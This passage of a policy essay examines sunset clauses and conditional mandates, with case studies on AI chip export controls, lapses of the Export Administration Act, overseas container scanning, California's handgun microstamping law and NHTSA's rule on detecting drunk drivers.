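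These descriptions fit two clauses. "At least" suggests that the negotiators may have replaced "24 months" with "18 months" in the rule on thresholds, in which case the ban would still last until BIS changed the definition. "Extends it for" suggests that they may have written an end date for the ban, after which Commerce could license a Blackwell chip without updating the strategy or winning an interagency vote. It is also unclear whether the 18 months would start when the bill became law or when Commerce submitted its strategy.

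The answer affects which president would decide, because President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Under the 24-month rule, the current administration could change the thresholds only if Commerce submitted the strategy by 20 January 2027, which is hardly possible if the bill becomes law around the turn of the year. Under an 18-month rule, Commerce would have until 20 July 2027. Khawam thought the longer lock would use up most of the president's term, and he warned that a ban timed for review as an administration leaves office signals distrust and invites resistance. The shorter period may have been a concession to win the administration's acquiescence, though the published accounts don't explain it.

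Commerce could keep refusing licences after the statutory ban ended, whichever clause the negotiators chose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets it control advanced chips, and the ban on Blackwell sales to China predates the bill. But the department would no longer be required to refuse. Chipmakers could then try to persuade officials to grant licences, and Congress would have to pass a new law to overrule their decisions.

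### Thirty days for Congress

The bill requires BIS to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips such as the H200. The notice must include the application, the proposed licence, a set of certifications and the analysis behind them. One certification is that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" exist to ensure that the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and never will. Others concern the supply of chips to American buyers and the US lead in total computing power.

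The first certification would be almost impossible to make if read strictly. Khawam notes that the Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely customer, as a Chinese military company, and no official can verify what a buyer will do with a chip in five years. BIS could use the wording to refuse nearly every application or, if it wanted to allow exports, certify that its licence conditions were good enough.

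In Mast's draft, Congress can block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. Banks's April text has the waiting period but no power to block, although Faisal's account of the December package includes a 30-day one. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Since the president's Commerce Department would issue the licence, Congress should expect a veto. Mast's draft has no fast-track procedure for bringing the resolution to a vote. It also doubles the notice period to 60 days for licences submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away, but still allows only 30 days to enact the resolution, which looks like an oversight.

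The model is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, under which Congress reviews large weapons sales. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law, and none has blocked a sale. He argues that the real scrutiny happens earlier, when the State Department shows the committees a proposed sale in confidence. If a senior member objects, the department generally delays the formal notice until the two sides have negotiated. The law doesn't require this practice, which works because both sides benefit from it. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee objection. Khawam doubts that the same habits would develop around chips, because the bill is designed to constrain an administration that opposes the bill's policy.

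Legislators would at least learn about a sale, and the government's reasons for it, before it happened. But the licence goes ahead if Congress does nothing. Representative Darrell Issa, who voted "present" in committee, raised a different concern in the Roll Call report. He feared that a review at the end of the process would delay chip production, and he suggested moving it to the beginning.

The MATCH Act, the third chip measure in the defence package, sets a deadline for other governments. It would restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, many of which come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) describes how the Commerce and State departments would review which controls the United States and its allies should share. Faisal reports that partner countries would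 have 150 days to align their rules. The deadline would put pressure on allies, but when it passed, officials would have learned only whether the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed, not whether the controls worked.

### The Act that kept expiring

Congress passed the Export Administration Act in September 1979 as the main legal basis for controlling civilian goods with military uses. It was due to expire on 30 September 1983. Congress intended to return to the law every few years to balance security against trade, as it had tried to do with earlier export laws.

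Legislators already had reason to doubt that an expiry date would force them to act. When the 1979 Act's predecessor lapsed in September 1976, President Ford kept its regulations in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 1982, a federal appeals court upheld convictions for exporting laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during that gap. By then Congress had passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign trade after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Presidents used IEEPA every time the 1979 Act lapsed.

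| The Act lapsed | Order that continued the controls | What ended the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1983, after a two-week extension | Executive Order 12444 | Extension of 5 December 1983 |
| 30 March 1984 | Executive Order 12470 | Export Administration Amendments Act, 12 July 1985 |
| 30 September 1990 | Executive Order 12730 | Extension of 27 March 1993 |
| 30 June 1994 | Executive Order 12923 | Extension of 5 July 1994, for less than seven weeks |
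| 20 August 1994 | Executive Order 12924 | Extension of 13 November 2000 |
| 20 August 2001 | Executive Order 13222 | Export Control Reform Act, 13 August 2018 |

The orders directed officials to keep applying the lapsed Act as far as the law allowed. The stated emergency was essentially that foreigners would have unrestricted access to American technology now that the Act had expired. Little changed for exporters, who still applied to the same office under the same regulations.

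The emergency powers also made compromise less necessary. In November 1990 Congress sent President George H. W. Bush a bill to renew and amend the Act. He refused to sign it, mainly because it would have forced him to impose sanctions over chemical weapons. Without IEEPA, he would have lost the power to control exports by vetoing the bill, but he had declared an emergency six weeks earlier, so the controls continued. In September 2001 the Senate passed a full replacement by 85 votes to 14. The House did not pass one, and the Act's lapse, which had begun that August, lasted 17 years.

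IEEPA also had a time limit, which failed in a similar way. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Each renewal required only a short notice, with no assessment of whether the controls were working. The same law requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but for more than 40 years neither did.

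The lapses did cause problems, mostly for enforcement. The 1979 Act allowed civil fines of up to $100,000 for breaking national security controls, while the limit under IEEPA was originally $10,000. Commerce's investigators lost their statutory police powers and had to work as specially deputised US marshals. Publishers and researchers sued for export licensing records, arguing that the Act's confidentiality clause had expired with it. They lost, but only after years of uncertainty. Congress raised the IEEPA penalties in 2006 and again in 2007, while the 1979 Act remained lapsed.

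Meanwhile the Act became outdated. Its drafters had assumed that Western countries would coordinate their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which its members dissolved in March 1994. A working sunset clause would have been most useful then. The Act expired that summer, but Congress didn't replace it for another 24 years. The Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date, passed as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2019, after alarm about China's acquisition of American technology had given both parties a reason to act. It left three of the old Act's sanctions provisions in place, and presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency to enforce them.

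### When an expiry date forces a review

The Export Administration Act lacked two things that a time limit needs to work. First, expiry had to threaten something the people in charge wanted to keep, and the emergency powers removed that threat. Second, somebody had to bring evidence to Congress before the expiry date. The Act required annual reports on how officials ran the system, but renewal did not require anyone to show that the controls had kept technology from an adversary or what they had cost.

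A firm end date for the chip ban would have a milder form of the first problem, because Commerce could keep refusing licences. Any sunset clause that Congress might add to the Chip Security Act would have the same problem. The Commerce Secretary could use existing powers to continue a tracking requirement past the sunset date, unless the clause also prohibited that.

Scholars disagree about whether time limits do more good than harm. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) gives the main argument in their favour. When legislators are unsure what a policy will do, a temporary law lets them decide in stages, using what they learn in the first period to set policy for the second. It also gives them more power over the agencies that hold the information, because an agency that wants its authority renewed has a reason to share what it knows. Khawam argues that a permanent chip ban reflects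 the threat assessment of one political moment, and that inertia can keep it in force after the reasons for it have gone.

Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011), which draws mostly on tax law, argues against temporary laws. Every expiry date gives interest groups another chance to lobby and politicians another chance to collect their donations. Temporary laws also make it harder for companies to plan, and they can hide the cost of a policy that everyone expects to continue. Congress created the federal research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981, for example, and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. The planning problem would be worse for chip tracking, since a company has little reason to build a good network of landmark servers for a requirement that may expire in three years.

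There is no reliable overall figure for how often legislatures renew expiring laws, but the known cases suggest that they usually do. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions, and in March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. Congress also often funds programmes without renewing them. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that Congress had provided $516 billion for 2024 to activities whose authorisation had expired. Renewal does not prove that a time limit failed, because a good law should survive its review, but these figures suggest that expiry alone rarely stops a programme that officials want to keep.

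Texas has a version with both of the missing parts. Since 1977 most state agencies there have had an abolition date, usually about 12 years apart, and a commission with its own staff has to study each agency and publish recommendations before the date arrives. If legislators do nothing, the agency closes. They have abolished around 40 agencies outright and merged more, and they have required changes at many of the survivors. But people can also use a credible threat of closure to pursue other aims. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have kept five agencies open, including the board that licenses doctors, to gain leverage for unrelated measures. The governor had to call a special session. An expiring chip mandate would give the same kind of leverage to its opponents and to anyone with a different grievance.

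Section 215, one of the two PATRIOT Act provisions that Congress extended in 2006, shows how much evidence can matter when a law comes up for renewal. The government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and legislators renewed it several times while most of the public knew nothing about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, exposed the programme in 2013. The following January, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then replaced it with a law that banned bulk collection. The expiry date had forced a vote each time, but only in 2015 did legislators have a public assessment of the programme, which they had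 because of Snowden's leak.

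## Scanning every shipping container: a pilot overtaken by a mandate

In October 2006 Congress ordered a trial of equipment for scanning US-bound shipping containers at foreign ports, and made any wider requirement conditional on proof that the equipment worked. Ten months later, before the trial had started, Congress replaced that condition with a fixed deadline of July 2012. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has repeatedly postponed the requirement and never enforced it.

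Legislators feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon or radioactive material in one of the millions of containers that reach the United States by sea each year. Officials thought this unlikely, but *Supply Chain Security* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites estimates that such an attack on a US port would cost between $58 billion and $1 trillion.

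### The same conditions, reversed

Congress set the terms of the pilot in the SAFE Port Act, which President Bush signed on 13 October 2006. The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to begin scanning every US-bound container at three foreign ports. Each container would pass through a radiation detector and an X-ray or gamma-ray imager, which can show shielding that hides radiation from the detector. A report to Congress was due 180 days later. The Secretary then had to extend scanning to all ports "as soon as possible, but not before" finding that the system met six conditions. This was a study-first provision because, without that finding, scanning would not be required beyond the pilot.

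The 9/11 Commission Act, which became law on 3 August 2007, rewrote the clause. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, bars any container loaded abroad on or after 1 July 2012 from entering the country unless it was first scanned at a foreign port. The Secretary may postpone the date by two years at a time, for one port or many, by certifying that at least two of six obstacles exist. Five of these obstacles are failures to meet the 2006 conditions.

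| 2006: no requirement until the Secretary finds that the system | 2007: the Secretary may extend the date by certifying any two of these |
|---|---|
| Does what the pilot had to do | Systems are not available to buy and install |
| Has a low enough false alarm rate | The false alarm rate is too high |
| Can operate at ports overseas | Ports overseas cannot buy, install or operate systems, for example for lack of space |
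| Can work with existing systems | Systems cannot work with existing ones |
| Does not significantly slow trade | Scanning would significantly slow trade |
| Flags suspicious cargo automatically | Systems do not flag suspicious cargo adequately |

If the scanners had met every condition except the one on false alarms, the requirement would have waited under the 2006 wording. Under the 2007 wording, the Secretary would have needed one more obstacle to grant an extension, and unscanned cargo would have had to stay out. The 2007 clause is a conditional deadline, although the trade press called its extensions waivers. Its date depends on findings about the equipment and its effects, whereas the Chip Security Act's waiver depends on foreign competition.

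The pilot had no results when the mandate passed. The first three ports began full operation ten weeks later, on 12 October 2007, and the results reached Congress in June 2008. The new law required the Secretary to use the pilot's lessons to set a date earlier than July 2012. Bad results could do no more than help justify an extension. Officials told GAO's auditors that the new law had changed the work at the ports from a feasibility test into the first phase of the requirement.

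### Seven ports

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency in charge, chose Port Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortés in Honduras and Southampton in Britain for the mandatory pilot. The Act asked the Secretary to consider ports with differing levels of trade, but these three together shipped only 2.4% of US-bound containers. CBP therefore also approached four larger or more complex ports. GAO's figures run to mid-2009.

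| Port | Scanning began | Share of US-bound containers imaged | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Qasim | October 2007 | 86% | 29,191 |
| Puerto Cortés | October 2007 | 78% | 188,438 |
| Southampton | October 2007 | 56% | 20,687 |
| Hong Kong | January 2008, ended April 2009 | 3% | 894,080 |
| Busan, South Korea | March 2009 | 5% | 720,582 |
| Salalah, Oman | Postponed | None | 55,053 |
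| Singapore | Withdrew before starting | None | Not given |

No port reached 100%. If the five active ports had kept up these rates for a year at 2008 volumes, they would have imaged about 247,000 containers, or 2.5% of the 9.8 million that came to the United States.

The results from the two big ports provide little evidence about scanning every container. Hong Kong scanned containers at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight. Truck drivers at both could decline to drive through the imager, so a driver who knew his cargo would fail inspection could have avoided the scan. CBP had already identified most of the scanned containers as high-risk.

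### Why containers went unscanned

Transshipped containers, which arrive on one ship and leave on another, were the hardest to scan. The scanners stood at the port gates, where every truck has to pass, but a transshipped container never goes through a gate and may be on the quay for only a few hours. Port officials estimated that transshipment accounted for about half of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87% at Singapore and 99% at Salalah.

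U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilots* says that the terminal at Southampton refused to send transshipped containers back through the gates, so American staff checked them with handheld radiation detectors. British customs had a conveniently placed imager, but told CBP that UK privacy law did not allow it to share the images unless a container had set off a radiation alarm. The Americans therefore received no images of containers that raised no alarm, and a well-shielded weapon would be in one of those.

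Cost ended the scanning of rail containers at Southampton. The terminal operator had been paying about $60 a container to move them from trains to trucks so that they could pass through the scanners, but it stopped in April 2008.

Other problems were more ordinary. Rain disabled Southampton's imager for almost two weeks, and heat damaged equipment at Port Qasim. The imaging portal was too low for British trucks, which may be nearly a foot taller than American ones. Some drivers in Hong Kong went through too fast for a readable image. A desk study might have predicted the heat in Pakistan, but it probably would have missed the problem with truck height.

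Host governments had their own reservations. British customs assigned 12 officers to the project, found that this took them away from domestic work such as intercepting drugs, and withdrew when its six-month agreement ended. Hong Kong's port officials saw no benefit to their own security. Officials in Asia and Europe told GAO that they had agreed to a trial with an end date. Congress had since made scanning permanent in American law, but that did not oblige foreign governments to continue. An earlier pilot clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Pilot integrated scanning system*, was more realistic, requiring the Secretary only to seek foreign governments' cooperation if the technology passed.

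### What the trial left out

The pilot had some successes. Scanning took three to five minutes a container, Southampton handled record volumes without delays, and officers in the United States could view a container's images, radiation readings and shipping data on one screen. According to FreightWaves' *Analyst*, James Carafano, a security analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that Congress would mistake such successes for proof that full scanning was sound policy.

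He had a point, because the trial measured how well containers moved through the equipment and hardly measured whether the equipment would find a bomb. U.S. Customs and Border Protection acknowledged that nobody had tested the system as a whole. The imagers had no automatic alarm, so detection depended on an officer noticing something odd in a picture. A chip-tracking pilot that only counted replies would have the same flaw.

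CBP concluded in a report that full scanning was possible "on a limited scale" at low-volume ports that handle mostly truck traffic. It considered this report the feasibility study that the 2006 Act had ordered. GAO disagreed, because the report did not analyse what other ports would need to install or what that would cost. GAO also asked for a comparison of costs and benefits. CBP officials replied that the law did not require one, because the scanning requirement came from Congress, not the agency.

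DHS and the Department of Energy had spent about $97 million by June 2009, nearly a fifth of it on Salalah, which had yet to scan a container. CBP roughly estimated that full scanning would need about 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each, or $20 billion before running costs. When Congress was considering the mandate, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had assumed that foreign ports would pay, but they mostly did not. In 2012 published estimates still ranged from $200 million to at least $16 billion, according to Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014*. That range, five years after the law passed, suggests that nobody had properly estimated the cost.

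In 2016, CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* gave a fuller estimate of $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years for equipment at 453 ports in 130 countries. Using only the 121 busiest ports would cost $12 billion to $22 billion. If other countries demanded the same of American exports, the cost could roughly double. Imaging every container on arrival at US ports would add only $4 billion to $8 billion to current spending and would need no foreign consent, but a weapon could go off in the harbour before anyone scanned it.

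### A date that keeps moving

DHS knew by 2009 that it would have to extend the deadline. CBP considered doing so port by port, with a survey of about two weeks at each. Surveying the 611 ports that shipped to the United States in 2008 would have taken one team more than 23 years. DHS later decided that it could certify obstacles common to all ports and issue a blanket extension.

Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, notified Congress of the first extension on 2 May 2012, about as late as the Act's 60-day notice period allowed. She cited the effect on trade and the lack of space at foreign ports, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline to 2016 and called full compliance "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. A third extension, in May 2016,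 ran to 2018.

The law sets no limit on renewals. To comply, the Secretary would have had to certify the obstacles again in 2018 and every two years since, most recently in 2026. The U.S. Code, in a copy certified by the Government Publishing Office in June 2025, still contains the requirement and its 2012 date. In 2018 Congress told the department to invite proposals for better scanners at least every five years, and to measure their false alarms and delays, but for use at American ports.

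The conditional deadline served its main purpose, because without it DHS would have had to turn away almost every container from July 2012 or openly ignore the law. The 2006 clause would also have prevented this, without requiring a letter every two years, because no Secretary could have honestly found that all six conditions were met. But under that clause DHS could have postponed scanning indefinitely by making no finding, so legislators who distrusted the department had some reason to want a date.

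The date also created uncertainty. European port operators told GAO that they did not want to buy scanners before DHS had set standards, in case the machines did not qualify. A blanket extension made this worse because it removed the incentive for ports that could have complied. Separate extensions would have identified those ports, but economists hired by CBP warned that shippers would move their business to ports without scanners.

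### Whether the mandate pushed the department

Supporters of a firm date can argue, with some evidence, that officials do more under a deadline they will miss than under no deadline. In January 2009, four international terminal operators began planning to buy and run scanners themselves and recover the cost through fees. CBP rejected the plan because it doubted that companies paid to move containers quickly would study the images carefully. In August 2010, three House members used the mandate to demand a schedule and a list of the barriers at each port, as SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010) reported. In 2016, the department asked for ideas on how to reach 100%. The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution* took this as a sign that the department was finally serious about the goal.

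The scanning record suggests the opposite. In June 2008, ten months after the mandate passed, CBP told senators that it would scan only on high-risk trade routes, according to FreightWaves' *SFI report throws cold water on box scan law*. GAO told Congress in 2012 that CBP had cut the programme from six ports to one. In 2016 CBP was imaging about 5% of incoming containers, the ones it considered high-risk. The four additional ports are weak evidence for the mandate, because in 2006 the government was already planning to expand beyond the original three.

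The pressure also damaged programmes that worked. CBP officers at Southampton said it became harder to get their British colleagues to open suspicious containers after the switch to full scanning. Officials in Singapore and South Korea told GAO that the United States could have the old programme of targeted inspections or the new one, but not both. Overall, the mandate led to very little scanning and mostly produced letters, plans and requests for information.

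### From containers to chips

Like container scanning, chip tracking would depend on foreign sites and host governments, since auditors and landmark servers both need local consent. Local privacy law could block the transfer of location data, as it blocked the transfer of Southampton's images. Agreeing to a six-month trial also does not commit a country to a permanent system. A trial in a few cooperative data centres would resemble the one at Puerto Cortés, and a busy hub with many resellers would be a harder test.

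Container scanning and chip checks are both hard to scale, but for different reasons. Every port needed its own lanes, building work and staff, whereas a chipmaker can send the same software update to every chip of a given model. BIS would also deal with far fewer parties than CBP did, because there are only a few chip designers to regulate. But a chip may need checking for years, while a port scans a container once, and each check could raise a false alarm.

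The container and chip rules differ most in the effects of a deadline that arrives too early. Enforcing the container rule would have halted much of America's seaborne trade, so every Secretary had an overwhelming reason to extend the deadline. A premature chip rule would hold up exports from a few companies but leave American shops stocked. An administration could tolerate that for quite a while, so exporters could not count on officials to grant an extension.

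## Mandates that depend on an agency's finding: handgun microstamping and alcohol detection in cars

In 2007 California passed a law requiring new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp an identifying code on every cartridge case they fire. The requirement would take effect only after the state's justice department certified that the technology was available free of patent restrictions. The department did so in 2013, when no pistol on sale in the United States had the feature, and manufacturers responded by keeping new models out of the state.

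By contrast, in 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers. NHTSA had three years to issue the rule, and could have up to three more if the rule could not meet existing legal standards. It has not proposed a rule, so carmakers do not have to install the technology.

The microstamping mandate depended on an agency's finding but still took effect prematurely, while the alcohol-detection law began with a deadline and has so far produced no mandate. The outcomes differ mainly because the two agencies had to find different things.

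### A certificate about patents

Microstamping uses a laser to engrave a code on a pistol's firing pin. With each shot, the pin strikes the base of the cartridge and should stamp the code into the metal. Police who find the spent case can then look up the pistol's make, model and serial number without having the weapon. The legislative history before Judges McKeown and Bybee in the federal appeals case *Pena v. Lindley* (2018) explains the idea's appeal. Police made no arrest in about 45% of California's homicides, and cartridge cases may be the only evidence after a drive-by shooting.

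California already kept a roster of handguns that dealers could sell, and anyone who sold an unlisted model risked up to a year in jail. The 2007 law made microstamping a condition for adding a semiautomatic pistol to the roster. The requirement was to start on 1 January 2010, provided that the department certified the technology as "available to more than one manufacturer unencumbered by any patent restrictions".

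The condition was presumably there to stop a single patent holder from charging gunmakers whatever it liked. At the California Supreme Court hearing in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the state's lawyers said that the certificate confirmed only the lack of patent restrictions, not the availability of the technology itself, even though "available" suggests something that a manufacturer can buy and fit. The department did not have to test-fire pistols, count how many codes an examiner could read, or find out how quickly someone could file a code off.

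The California Department of Justice sent its *Certification of Microstamping Technology pursuant to Penal Code section 31910, subdivision (b)(7)(A)* (2013) to dealers, laboratories and manufacturers on 17 May 2013, more than three years after the law's date of 1 January 2010. Manufacturers got this extra time only because patents delayed the certification. If the department had been able to certify in 2009, the mandate would have started on the original date, whatever state the technology was in.

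### Manufacturers stay away

Gunmakers could easily avoid the requirement because it did not apply to models already on the roster. They could keep selling those models as long as they paid a fee and the guns did not fail a retest. Smith & Wesson announced in 2014 that it would pull some guns from California rather than comply, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The gun buyers who brought *Pena* reported that no manufacturer had submitted a compliant pistol and that the state admitted it did not know whether any ever would.

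The roster shrank from 1,273 handguns at the end of 2013 to 744 in March 2017, and the number of semiautomatic pistols on it fell from 883 to 496. The stamping rule may not have caused the whole decline, since a model can also drop off the roster because nobody pays its fee, but new designs were not replacing the ones that left.

The two judges disagreed about whether manufacturers were unable or unwilling to comply. McKeown, who wrote the majority opinion, concluded that they could meet the standard but had "chosen not to". The state had evidence that stamping was accurate 96% of the time and would add $3 to $10 to the cost of a pistol. The inventor, Todd Lizotte, had demonstrated it to seven police departments. The industry's statements used phrases such as "appears infeasible" and gave few details. Bybee would have sent the question back to the lower court, because the state's testing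 protocol was so demanding that it might amount to a ban on new pistols.

Neither side's evidence was strong. The state relied heavily on the technology's inventor, and a demonstration at a police range covers only a few of the pistols and ammunition brands in use. The manufacturers had not seriously tried to build a compliant gun. An independent trial before certification would have given the judges better evidence, but the law did not require one.

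The mandate also held back safety features unrelated to tracing. California requires new pistols to have an indicator that shows when the chamber is loaded and a mechanism that stops the gun from firing without its magazine. Under the 2007 law, a new model with both features still could not join the roster unless it stamped its cartridges, while older models with neither stayed on sale. A federal judge blocked the stamping rule in 2023, and new pistols joined the roster. In May 2025 the state told an appeals court, in the *Appellants' Supplemental Brief* (2025), that more than a dozen companies were producing pistols with both features for sale in California.

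### "The law never requires impossibilities"

The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, challenged the requirement in state court. It relied on a maxim that California put into its Civil Code in 1872: "The law never requires impossibilities." The trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the NSSF could present its evidence and that judges could strike down the requirement if compliance proved impossible.

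In June 2018 the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding whether stamping was possible. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that it was impossible and still upheld the requirement. They explained that judges can use the maxim to interpret a statute, and to excuse someone from a duty when the legislature would not have wanted to impose it, but not to invalidate the statute. They also held that once the department had certified the technology, the courts could not make exceptions for impossibility.

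This gave the certificate more legal force than its contents justified. The department's finding was about patents, but it meant manufacturers could no longer ask a court to excuse them on engineering grounds. Justice Ming Chin agreed that the requirement should stand but objected to this part of the ruling, since the majority had just accepted that impossibility can sometimes excuse non-compliance. According to Government Technology, he thought the court should have said more clearly that manufacturers would have a valid defence if prosecuted. Even a good defence would not have helped sales much, because few companies would launch a product they expected to have to defend in a criminal trial.

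Larry Keane, the NSSF's general counsel, told the Star Tribune that the association had only wanted to block enforcement until compliance became possible. In effect, he was asking the court to add a study-first provision the legislators had not written. The state's lawyers acknowledged that the technology was "emerging" but said legislators often pass laws to force an industry to innovate. Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018) welcomed the decision because environmental laws often set standards that existing equipment cannot meet, and a ruling for the NSSF would have invited polluters to make the same argument.

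Such laws can work. McKeown cited airbags, which carmakers had once called impracticable. By NHTSA's count, airbags saved nearly 40,000 lives between 1987 and 2012. But a law can force innovation only if refusing to innovate costs companies money. Carmakers eventually had to put airbags in every new car, while gunmakers could keep selling the pistols they already made.

The state supreme court noted that the NSSF had not challenged the certificate itself. Such a challenge might have settled whether "available" meant anything more than free of patents. The NSSF had not made a constitutional argument either. *Pena* rejected one five weeks later, but in 2022 the US Supreme Court began to require gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. Judge Cormac Carney applied that test in *Boland v. Bonta* and found that the stamping rule and both safety features violated the Second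 Amendment (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law*, 2023). His ruling stopped the mandate after ten years, on grounds that did not depend on whether the technology was ready.

### From "available" to "viable"

California had already made the task easier once. *Microstamping & Ballistic Identification in California*, by the gun control advocacy group Giffords, explains that a later law required the gun to mark cartridges from one place instead of two. The law also directed the state to remove three older pistols from the roster for each new stamping model. That would have made it harder to keep selling old designs, but only after somebody had produced a new one.

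In September 2023 California replaced the 2007 requirement. An amended draft of the new bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB452*, would have barred dealers from January 2027 from selling pistols that did not microstamp cartridges, and its summary mentions no finding about whether the technology worked. The enacted law delayed the ban by a year and made it depend on two findings. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out the steps.

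| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | The department finds stamping "technologically viable" |
| 1 September 2025 | Deadline for performance standards |
| 1 January 2026 | Deadline to start accepting licence applications from companies that make the parts |
| 1 July 2026 | Deadline for grants or contracts to help licensed companies supply parts at a reasonable cost |
| 1 July 2027 | Deadline to decide whether the parts or finished pistols are commercially available |
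| 1 January 2028 | Dealers' duty begins, if both findings are positive |

As of December 2026, California does not require any pistol to stamp its cartridges. The old requirement is gone, so the state treats that part of the *Boland* appeal as moot. The new requirement, which would apply to dealers, will not begin unless the department finds that the parts or the pistols are on the market.

The new law, unlike the old one, lets the department start the mandate even if every large manufacturer still refuses to take part. A dealer or gunsmith can fit an engraved firing pin made by another company and certify the pistol. The California Legislature also let either reasonably priced parts or a choice of finished pistols satisfy the availability test. The ban would also cover more pistols than the old one, because it applies to any semiautomatic pistol that is made or reaches a dealer from 2028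 onwards, including models that have been on the roster for years.

The same department investigates the technology, writes the performance standards, licenses the suppliers, pays some of them, and then decides whether supply is good enough. The statute gives none of these jobs to an outside body, although certified laboratories test the parts. A department that has spent public money on suppliers may be reluctant to find that they have failed.

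"Viable" is a better test than "free of patents" because the department at least had to examine whether guns could make the marks, but it is still a low bar. The 2025 finding was that an engraved firing pin can print a unique code on the cases of cartridges its gun fires. New Jersey had made its own positive finding in February 2024, in the New Jersey Department of Law and Public Safety's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024), under a law that called for live-fire evidence. Neither finding establishes how often police could read a code from a real crime scene, or whether it would lead them to a suspect.

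NIST, the federal standards agency, has since reviewed these questions in response to a request from the chairman of the House science committee. Two critics of microstamping quote its August 2026 letter at length: NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, and *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, from the firearms blog Cat Outdoors. The passages they quote are specific, though they may be the most damaging ones in the letter.

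In some studies examiners could read codes after as many as 2,500 shots, but results varied with the pistol and the ammunition, and powder residue could obscure the marks. Nobody had run a large, independent blind study, so NIST could not estimate error rates in real use. Anyone could remove the code with a sharpening stone or a small file, or replace the firing pin, and the gun would still work. Lizotte estimated the cost at $3 to $10 a gun, while the industry estimated more than $200.

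California's finding and NIST's letter are compatible because the state asked whether a gun can make the mark, while NIST asked how reliably the mark would help identify a gun whose owner might not want it identified. The H100 demonstration likewise did not establish how reliably timed signals would work when a chip's owner might not cooperate.

The letter also suggests what the trade associations might have got from the NIST review they proposed for chips. The agency had never researched microstamping, so it summarised other people's studies and delivered the result 75 days late. A review like this is useful for finding gaps in the evidence, but Congress would need to order and pay for tests to fill them.

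### A deadline for detecting drunk drivers

In 2023, 12,429 people died on American roads in crashes involving a driver at or above the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, about 30% of all road deaths. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, was meant to reduce such deaths. It told the Transportation Secretary, who acts through NHTSA, to issue a final rule within three years requiring alcohol detection technology in new passenger vehicles.

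The technology must work passively, without any action by the driver. It can monitor how someone drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both, and it must be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The statute requires both kinds of detection to be accurate but does not define accuracy.

If the Secretary determines that a rule cannot meet the standards of the existing vehicle safety law, the deadline moves back by up to three years, to November 2027. That law requires every safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Until NHTSA issues the rule, it must report to Congress at least once a year on why it has not done so, what technology is in use, what manufacturers can install, and when it expects to finish. Once the rule is issued, manufacturers get two to three years to comply, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving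 Is Within Reach* (2023).

NHTSA has taken one formal step towards a rule. On 5 January 2024 it published an advance notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), which asked the public for information and received more than 3,000 comments. An advance notice comes before a proposed rule and does not commit the agency to any particular requirement. The November 2024 deadline passed without a rule. NHTSA sent Congress its first annual explanation on 13 December 2024, four weeks late, and the next one in February 2026.

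NHTSA's February 2026 report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, repeats that the agency is committed to a rule. Its section on the anticipated timeline lists the remaining problems but gives no date. The report describes the three-year extension but does not say that the Secretary has made the determination needed to use it. Either way, carmakers have nothing to obey until a rule exists, because the statute places its duty on the Secretary.

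### Why 99.9% was not enough

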